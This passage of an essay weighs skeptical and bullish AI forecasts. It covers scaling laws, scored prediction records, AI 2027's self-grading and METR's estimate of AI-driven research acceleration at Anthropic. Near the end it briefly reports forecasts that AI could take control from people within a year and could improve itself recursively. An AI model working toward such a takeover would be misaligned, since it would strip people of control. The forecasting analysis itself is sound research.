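| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 predicts text hardly better than GPT-4o did, yet it scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made by scaling up pretraining, has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both reasoning models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130,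 133 and 140.

Progress also seems to have sped up. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of software tasks models can complete had been doubling about every 3.5 months, compared with METR's earlier estimate of seven months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception, WeirdML V2, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, this partly supports Marcus's view that the gains are uneven.

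The speed-up may also be temporary. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that companies could at first multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly because it was small compared with pretraining. Once the two are about equal, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total spending. This is hard to test with results from 2026, because pretraining also began to improve again.

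### Was there a wall?

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Marcus was therefore right that something had stalled, at least at OpenAI. But the stall ended in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year since 2022 and then began falling at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

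Supporters of scaling can explain the pause without giving up their central claim. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If loss had stayed flat in 2026, this would have been an ad hoc excuse. The recovery makes the explanation plausible, but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact.

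The faster fall in loss has not sped up capability gains by as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same pretraining loss still improved about half as fast as the best did overall. Much of the progress therefore came from something other than lower pretraining loss, although the leading companies' unpublished models may differ.

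### Does scale suffice?

Jared Kaplan, who helped lead the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the very strongest models may still have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models.

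Algorithmic progress here means getting the same result from less computation. A supporter of scaling can correctly answer that making a method 100 times as efficient has the same effect in the equation as using 100 times the computation. With the 2020 exponent, either change lowers the loss by about 21 per cent. But people had to find the better methods, and nothing in the scaling laws guaranteed that they would. Kaplan's statement therefore counts against the claim that companies only had to run a known method on bigger computers. The old method might have produced the same abilities with vastly more computation, but nobody is likely to pay to test this.

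Much of the improvement may have come from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the figure in Kaplan's statement, so the proportions may be different for large models. If they are similar, the result is a little awkward for Sutton, because choosing training data takes a good deal of human judgement.

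Scale still matters in two ways that Kaplan's statement could obscure. Some methods help only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers also need computers to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

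labour^0.55 × computation for research^0.45

With the same staff, ten times the computation would then make progress 2.8 times as fast. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, explains that laboratories need it to run experiments, generate artificial training data and do reinforcement learning.

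This defence goes too far if it counts every use of a computer as scaling, including experiments used to find better algorithms. That would be monster-barring, because no result could then show that scaling was insufficient. The claim is testable when a researcher keeps the method fixed and predicts what more computation alone will achieve, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's loss.

### Radiologists, robotaxis and other expired dates

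In November 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals employ more radiologists than before. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since Hinton's forecast. American radiology training programmes offered a record number of places that year.

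Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His claim about the direction has no deadline, which makes it much harder to refute than what he said in 2016. His advice would have done harm if medical schools had followed it, because there is now a shortage of radiologists.

Other leaders in the field have missed dates too.

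| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Musk, 2015: fully autonomous cars in about two years | Missed. |
| Musk, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed. |
| Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Missed. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. |
| Musk, 2020: AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | Missed. In 2024 he named the end of 2025, and he has since moved the date to 2027. |
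| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI will write 90 per cent of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in a year | Missed for the industry. He later said the first part was true within Anthropic and at some other companies. |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce | Partly right. Programmers adopted agents quickly, but most companies saw little change in their results. |

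Musk's record is the worst because he kept replacing one confident date with another without explaining what had gone wrong. Amodei's revision is better, but it narrows his claim to his own company. His March 2025 claim had no such limit, and one would expect AI to write the most code at a company that develops coding models.

### A working method and a wrong date

By the rule applied to the skeptics, a failed forecast counts only against the claims that led to it. Hinton's advice depended on three assumptions:

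1. Neural networks would soon read scans better than radiologists.
2. Reading scans is most of what hospitals need radiologists for.
3. Hospitals, insurers and regulators would let software take over as soon as it was good enough.

Only the first is about deep learning. The growing number of radiologists is better evidence against the other two than against the first, since radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures. Someone could accept the scaling laws and still have advised students to go into radiology.

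Musk's forecasts about cars are harder to separate from the technology. He argued in 2019 that Tesla would succeed because its customers' cars supplied far more driving data than any rival had, so the long delay is evidence that more data did not solve the problem as quickly as he expected. It is weak evidence against deep learning in general, because Waymo's taxis drive themselves and also rely on neural networks, along with laser sensors and detailed maps.

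Supporters of scaling who use this distinction to discount Musk's failed predictions can't then count another executive's lucky date as evidence for the programme. Company leaders also have a reason to name early dates, because they are raising money from investors.

To predict when AI will be able to do a particular job, a forecaster has to estimate how fast computation and algorithms will improve, what loss will result, what a model with that loss can learn to do, and how soon employers will use it. Scaling laws help estimate the loss. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work. His loss curve may make such a burst more plausible, but does not show when it would happen.

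## What do systematic scorings of both camps show?

Scoring many forecasts does not produce a clear winner. Independent forecasters badly underestimated how fast models would improve at mathematics. Enthusiasts mostly named dates that were too early, and both groups underestimated how much AI companies would earn. The results also depend heavily on which claims the scorer counts.

### Counting a skeptic's claims

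The largest scoring, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026), covers 2,218 claims from 474 posts that Marcus published on Substack from May 2022. Dave Goldblatt had two language models, Claude and ChatGPT, extract the claims and judge them by the evidence available on 2 March 2026. Among the claims that could be judged, Marcus was right more often than wrong.

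Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms, such as security weaknesses. In a discussion on the news site frontpage, Goldblatt said that the evidence supported 57 per cent of 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41 per cent of 63 claims about a financial bubble. The evidence was strongest against the claim that deep learning is hitting a wall, which Marcus made more often as contrary evidence accumulated.

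No person checked the verdicts. Claude, whose scores Goldblatt used for these figures, relied on its own judgement and recorded no reasons or sources, so readers can't find out why it accepted, for instance, that Tesla's product names may have caused deaths. ChatGPT, used as a cross-check, relied on AI companies' own documentation, which is unlikely to confirm much criticism of them. Goldblatt conceded that without sources the dataset was "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict".

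Even with better checking, the scoring would give every claim equal weight. "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand" counts as much as a forecast about the future of the field. Suppose a critic writes 99 times that chatbots make mistakes and once that progress is about to stop. If progress continues, the critic would score 99 per cent despite being wrong about what readers most wanted to know.

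The bubble claims had no deadline, so when the models marked some as contradicted in March, this meant only that the crash had not happened yet. On 5 November 2026, eight months after the scoring date, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Marcus on AI* that the bubble "may finally have popped". If he is right, some of the claims marked as contradicted will become correct.

Ed Zitron, another skeptic, did much worse. Zitron, a writer who runs a public relations firm, argues that AI companies are doomed and that their models have stopped improving. For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts himself. He found Zitron wrong about almost everything. For example, Zitron had said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive should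 be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million.

Luu left out some predictions that could hardly fail. In one, Zitron said OpenAI would either collapse within 12 to 24 months or raise a lot more money. It raised the money, so a generous scorer could have given him a point. Enthusiasts benefit from generous scoring too. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say 86 per cent of his predictions came true, but Luu checked the same predictions as worded and found that only 7 per cent had.

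### Why a hit rate needs probabilities

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades its own forecasts in public. It made 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The success rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if each partial success counts as half.

These figures don't show whether the forecasts were good. Being right half the time is impressive if everyone else thought the events very unlikely, and poor if the events were nearly certain. Brooks's "no earlier than" dates have the same weakness.

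Forecasters can avoid this by stating probabilities. A standard measure, the Brier score, compares each probability, p, with the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the pace of AI progress, published ten predictions of this kind in January 2026. She gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance for each of five harder ones. She scored the predictions on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

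| Area | 80% task | By August | 20% task | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
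| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably possible | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |

Cotra hesitated over the last task because several people told her that AI agents could find new results but could not explain them well enough to write the paper. She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, while video and logistics were roughly on schedule.

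If her probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should succeed, for a Brier score of 0.16. If all five easier tasks and the mathematics paper succeed, she will score 0.10. The difference comes from one extra success, so it can't show whether she was skilful or lucky. She also points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

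Probabilities also show how much a failed prediction should count. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash by the revenue of three companies. One side put the chance of a crash by the end of 2026 at about 25 per cent, and the other at about 4 per cent. A crash would be about six times as likely on the first view as on the second (0.25 ÷ 0.04), but the absence of a crash would be only 1.3 times as likely on the second view as on the first (0.96 ÷ 0.75). The absence of a crash would therefore be weak evidence against the first side, though it would be strong evidence against someone who had called a crash certain.

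### Grading a whole scenario

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project compared the first months of its own scenario with what happened. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast the real figure had moved relative to the scenario, with a score of 1 meaning on schedule.

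They put the overall pace at about 65 per cent. They found progress surprisingly slow on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best score rose only to 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

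The overall figure is less exact than it looks. The forecasters averaged their scores by category, because seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power, and got between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging the individual scores would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Progress on METR's measure of how long a coding task models can complete scored 1.04 against their forecasting model, but 0.66 against the graph they had published, which contained an error. The lower score is the right one for judging what they published.

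They also judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule, but they were grading themselves and admit that some of the predictions were easy. The scenario's account of how companies train chatbots was already true when they wrote it.

At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the advance to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. AI Futures Project pushed this back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down. It later began to move its forecasts earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming.

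Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also changed their method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They conceded that nobody knows how long a task a model must complete before it counts as an automated coder, or whether any finite length would be enough. They added two other forecasting methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

By November they thought that reality was ahead of the scenario in one important respect, AI's effect on the pace of research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, this would put AI's effect five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company would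 do better research with AI alone than with the best human researchers working without AI.

The earlier 65 per cent and the later five-month lead measure different things. The first combined many indicators, while the second rests on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Still, the authors have publicly recorded revisions in both directions, and their latest forecast could be proved wrong within 13 months.

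### A bet against short timelines

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu tried to make the opposite view testable. A LessWrong post had given a more than 30 per cent chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years, which they thought much too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would occur by the start of 2026.

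Four of the milestones were high scores on tests: the MATH collection of competition problems, the 57-subject exam MMLU, a set of programming problems, and the Mathematical Olympiad. One was a training run costing a billion dollars or using an equally extraordinary amount of computation. The other two were a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at human speed, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

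Barnett conceded in March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, although he did not think he had technically lost yet. Besiroglu conceded that December. They would have lost anyway, since o1 passed 90 per cent on MATH in 2024 and two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025. In a retrospective, Barnett wrote that anyone familiar with the tests could have seen that the predictions were poor. For example, scoring 80 per cent on MMLU is easier than it sounds because guessing earns 25 per cent.

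The bet did not settle the original disagreement. Critics pointed out that a person could give dangerous AI a 30 per cent chance and still decline the bet, because taking it at even odds requires being more than 50 per cent confident that the milestones will be met. The disputed post's author expected progress on MMLU and programming but not on dishwashing or driving, and thought AI could become dangerous without being able to do either. Barnett saw a "huge gap" between doing well on a few tests and reshaping the economy. He lost the bet, but the economic figures for 2026 support him on that point.

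Besiroglu later took the other side of a similar bet and won. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong review, he bet Daniel Litt that within five years AI could write papers worthy of a top mathematics journal for at most $100,000 each.

### Forecasters outside the camps

Forecasting contests avoid some of the problems with individual claims, because everyone answers the same questions by the same date. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest to forecast scores on several AI tests. The best score on MATH was then about 7 per cent. As he reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but it reached 50.3. They expected 57.1 per cent on MMLU, and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5. Progress was slower than they expected, however, at making image classifiers resist adversarial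 examples.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of Olympiad gold by the end of 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. One such miss proves little, but across four questions about AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for the experts. These questions were related, so one mistaken assumption about the pace of progress could have skewed all four answers.

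AI researchers' forecasts have also changed quickly. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey a year earlier. When researchers were asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording strongly influenced the answers. A forecaster who cites only one of these dates can make researchers look bullish or skeptical, depending on which one they choose.

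The institute's newer panel, LEAP, asks experts about AI's practical effects. They expect people to use AI in 18 per cent of working hours by 2030, up from 2 per cent.

### Which way do the errors lean?

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls it conventional wisdom that people underestimate AI's progress on tests and overestimate its usefulness in practice. The numbers support only part of this. The table includes results from a survey of forecasters by the organisation Sage, in which Cotra took part.

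| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest: MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest: MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Sage survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| An enthusiast on social media: Humanity's Last Exam, end of 2025 | 75% | 37% |
| Cotra: Epoch Capabilities Index, end of 2026 | 169 | 174 by November |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
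| Cotra: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2025 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion |

Forecasts of test scores were much too low for 2022, too high for 2025, and too low again for 2026. Revenue was higher than predicted in both cases, and respondents to the Sage survey underestimated it by about half. Part of Cotra's error may come from the survey's starting figure for 2024, which was perhaps $4.5 billion when it should have been $6.4 billion. Starting from $6.4 billion, her growth rate would have given about $24 billion, still too low.

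Forecasters more clearly overestimated how soon AI would take over whole jobs. One enthusiast in the LessWrong review predicted that within six months the AI agent Manus would be fast and reliable enough to replace half of all white-collar jobs. Amodei's prediction about code is another example. Companies spent more on AI than forecasters expected but mostly kept their employees.

The review considered 12 predictions about 2025 from both camps. Nine were too optimistic about AI. The only fully correct one was Marcus's forecast that no system would do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of the year. But forecasts of modest progress are rarely quoted, and the reviewer, who had picked notable, specific claims, warned that people who make such claims about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

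In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts less so, and that only company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The result suits Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, although he admits his own figures were also too low. The different periods explain much of the disagreement, because Todd's includes the rapid progress of 2026.

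Even company leaders were sometimes too cautious. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. Two of the failed predictions in the review also look better if allowed a delay of about that length. The AI commentator Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and the Navier–Stokes proof came about nine months after his deadline. The other prediction was a score of 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent, with tools, for Claude Fable 5.2. Todd's rule would have worked badly for Musk's predictions about robotaxis or Hinton's about radiologists, which are already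 years late.

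## How should alignment researchers weigh skeptical and bullish forecasts now?

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, should weigh a forecast by the kind of claim it is rather than by who makes it. Skeptics deserve little weight when they say networks will never gain some ability, but much more when they say AI will stay unreliable or spread slowly. Forecasts that AI will soon take over AI research matter most for safety but have the shortest track record, so a sensible plan has to work whether or not they come true.

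### What a verdict allows

Suppose Lakatos's test condemned one camp's programme as degenerating. Feyerabend argued that nothing useful would follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument as a dilemma:

1. If scientists have to abandon a degenerating programme and funders have to stop paying for it, they will kill some programmes that would have recovered.
2. If nobody has to do anything, the verdict is idle. It resembles a police force that may call people criminals but can never arrest them.

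Lakatos replied that a philosopher can judge how a programme has done so far without advising its supporters to leave. He thought they could carry on as long as they admitted which predictions had failed. He was not consistent about this, because he also thought journals should reject most papers from degenerating programmes and foundations should refuse to fund them. The encyclopedia still calls the dilemma an open problem.

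The best warning against acting too firmly on such verdicts comes from Lakatos's own circle. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, applied the test to research on why groups differ in average IQ. He judged the programme that looked for environmental causes to be degenerating compared with its rival, which looked for hereditary ones. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported massive rises in scores across 14 countries. The higher-scoring groups were the children or grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones, so heredity could not explain the difference. A funder who had followed Urbach's verdict would have stopped funding the environmental programme shortly before it overtook its rival.

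Urbach may have read the evidence available in 1974 correctly, but a discovery he could not have taken into account made his verdict out of date. The same could happen to any verdict on deep learning. That is a reason to keep some funding for a losing programme, such as LeCun's work on learning from video, but not to believe its forecasts in the meantime.

*Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) adds a third category for programmes that are neither progressing nor degenerating. A programme is stagnant when outside constraints prevent the experiments that would test it, as in parts of fundamental physics. Branahl thinks nobody can evaluate such a programme until the constraints lift, so its lack of results should not count against it.

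Few skeptics of deep learning could use this defence. Anyone can test a new model within hours of its release, and Branahl excludes programmes that have plenty of data but no theory to explain it. The category fits some alignment research better. Nobody can yet directly test methods for controlling AI far more capable than people, because no such AI exists.

### Turning a record into a weight

A researcher who reads that a critic has been wrong five times out of six still has to decide how much to believe the critic's next claim, and can use Bayes' rule to do so. The figures below are invented to show the method.

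Suppose the critic names six abilities and predicts that AI will still lack each one in three years. If the critic's theory is informative, each ability stays absent with probability 0.8. If the theory is worthless, each stays absent with probability 0.3, since some abilities take longer than three years anyway. Suppose AI then gains five of the six within the three years.

1. An arrival has probability 0.2 if the theory is informative and 0.7 if it isn't, so each one multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29.
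2. The one ability that stays absent multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7.
3. Together, the six results multiply the odds by (0.2/0.7)⁵ × (0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.0051.
4. A reader who began with even odds should now put them at about 1 to 197.

This is too harsh unless the six results are independent, and such results rarely are. A single new training method may produce several abilities at once, as reinforcement learning did for mathematics, programming and planning. If the six results provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the multiplier is 0.0051 raised to the power 2/6, or about 0.17, and the odds fall only to about 1 to 6.

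| Assumption | Odds that the theory is informative | Chance that the next named ability stays absent for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Before any results | 1 to 1 | 55% |
| Six independent results | 1 to 197 | 30% |
| Two results' worth of evidence | 1 to 6 | 37% |

The last column matters most for planning. The two ways of counting give very different results for the theory but nearly the same result for the next ability. Even a reader who no longer believes the critic should give the ability a 30 per cent chance of not arriving in time, so refuting a skeptic is a poor argument that something will happen soon.

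The calculation also assumes that the six claims are a fair sample. If a critic's opponents picked embarrassing claims on purpose, the result reflects their selection more than the theory.

### One report, many forecasts

Bullish forecasts need the same discount, because many of the newest ones respond to a single document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work behind it. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that the company's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

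When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. One possible reason is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

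Lifland and colleagues inferred from the report that AI now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, since 80 per cent of the additional 0.9 in a 1.9-fold speedup is about 0.7. With a 1.4-fold speedup, the same calculation would give only about 1.3.

A speed-up of 1.7 was far outside what the forecasters had expected. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given it a probability below 4 per cent. Their revision was principled because they admitted that the model had failed, listed possible reasons without settling on one, and issued a new forecast that could also be proved wrong. Assuming that companies don't deliberately slow down, the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all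 white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They used six methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because at least three of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about its own work. If those figures are misleading, several of the methods will be wrong together, just as several of a skeptic's predictions can fail because of one new training technique.

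The same caution applies to the people who changed their minds that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take control from people within six to 12 months, and that Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Both presumably had reasons besides METR's report, but a reader should not count each new forecast as a separate confirmation of it.

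### What each camp now expects

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score the State of AI Report's latest forecast, which consists of the words "AGI 2027". The report counts a forecast with several conditions as correct only if all of them are met, but this one has no conditions. The expert panel LEAP, by contrast, defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks and costs at most five times as much as a person. The panel's median forecast for its arrival is 2050.

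The 23-year gap comes partly from the definition and partly from timing. LEAP's survey closed on 11 May 2026, before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn and before METR's report. Its next survey will show whether these changed the experts' minds.

Marcus remains skeptical. In December 2026 he repeated at a conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. He has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars that Musk's forecasts are wrong, and Marcus says Musk never replied.

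| Kind of claim | Forecast | Date | Stated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Musk: AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | None |
| Ability | Marcus: AI can't do eight of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage | End of 2027 | Judges decide whether each task is feasible |
| Ability | LEAP: AGI | Median 2050 | Beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks |
| Reliability | Marcus: models keep inventing facts | None | No error rate given |
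| Autonomy | Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | A company would rather use AI alone than the best human researchers without AI |
| Adoption | Narayanan and Kapoor: economic transformation is slow | Decades | No large job losses soon after AI masters a profession's main skill |
| Adoption | Brooks: driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | A count of cities |

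The forecasts about autonomy, meaning how much work AI can do without people directing it, are the most dramatic in the table, but they have a fairly clear test. The claim about reliability has no date or error rate, even though skeptics have been right most consistently on that claim.

### Why the kind of claim matters more than the person

A single score for each forecaster would mislead, because most are good at one kind of forecast and bad at another. Marcus forecast hallucinations well but did badly on when progress would stall. Brooks was right that household robots would take a long time but about eight years too pessimistic about Waymo's taxis. Hinton foresaw what networks could learn but misjudged how hospitals would use them.

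Networks have acquired most of the abilities that critics said they could not learn, so "LLMs will never do this" deserves little weight by itself. Such a claim deserves more weight when the critic explains which tasks should stay hard and which similar ones should not, as McCoy and colleagues did when they predicted that models would do worse on tasks involving improbable text. The weight should also depend on the field, because AI exceeded Cotra's forecasts by much more in mathematics than in video or logistics.

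**Reliability.** Skeptics have been right that errors persist, and researchers should expect the next models to make some too. The remaining dispute is about how often, so researchers should look for error rates measured on the task in question and give little weight to general claims from either side.

Forecasts of AI autonomy have erred in both directions within two years. In 2025, progress ran at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, and in 2026 it overtook the same team's forecasting model. An honest forecast therefore has to give a wide range of dates. Forecasts may also become harder to score, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure.

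Skeptics have their best record on adoption, and anyone who predicts sudden economic change should have to explain why this technology will spread faster than earlier ones. But slow adoption in places like hospitals is weak evidence that AI companies will be slow to automate their own research. A company that uses its own model in its own laboratory needs no regulator's approval and no customers, and it can reorganise the work whenever it likes. METR found signs of rapid acceleration at Anthropic while most American businesses did not use AI at all.

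### Should track records count at all?

Mowshowitz says, "Past predictive failures are not what is important. What matters is what happens next." He also asks why people needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace. He thinks most of those who changed their forecasts in November should have done so earlier.

He is right whenever readers can examine the evidence themselves. Once a model has proved a theorem and a computer has checked the proof, nobody needs to know how often its critics were wrong before. A record of old failures can also mislead when the technology changes. The failures of image classifiers in 2018 are a poor guide to agents that write and test their own programs.

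But readers often can't examine the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) This may be the most important claim in the report, but Anthropic's redactions mean outsiders have to take much of it on trust. When a forecast depends on the judgement of people who saw confidential data, one of the few things readers can check is how good those people's past judgements were.

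A good forecasting record can also mislead. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra declined to raise her probabilities of extreme outcomes just because AI had reached her milestones early. Her success at forecasting whether AI can play Pokémon is little evidence that she can forecast whether it will automate a research laboratory. She still thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could begin in 2026.

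### Planning for short and long timelines

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, but not far below. He concludes that a plan is not good if it needs longer than that, or if it would fail and has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

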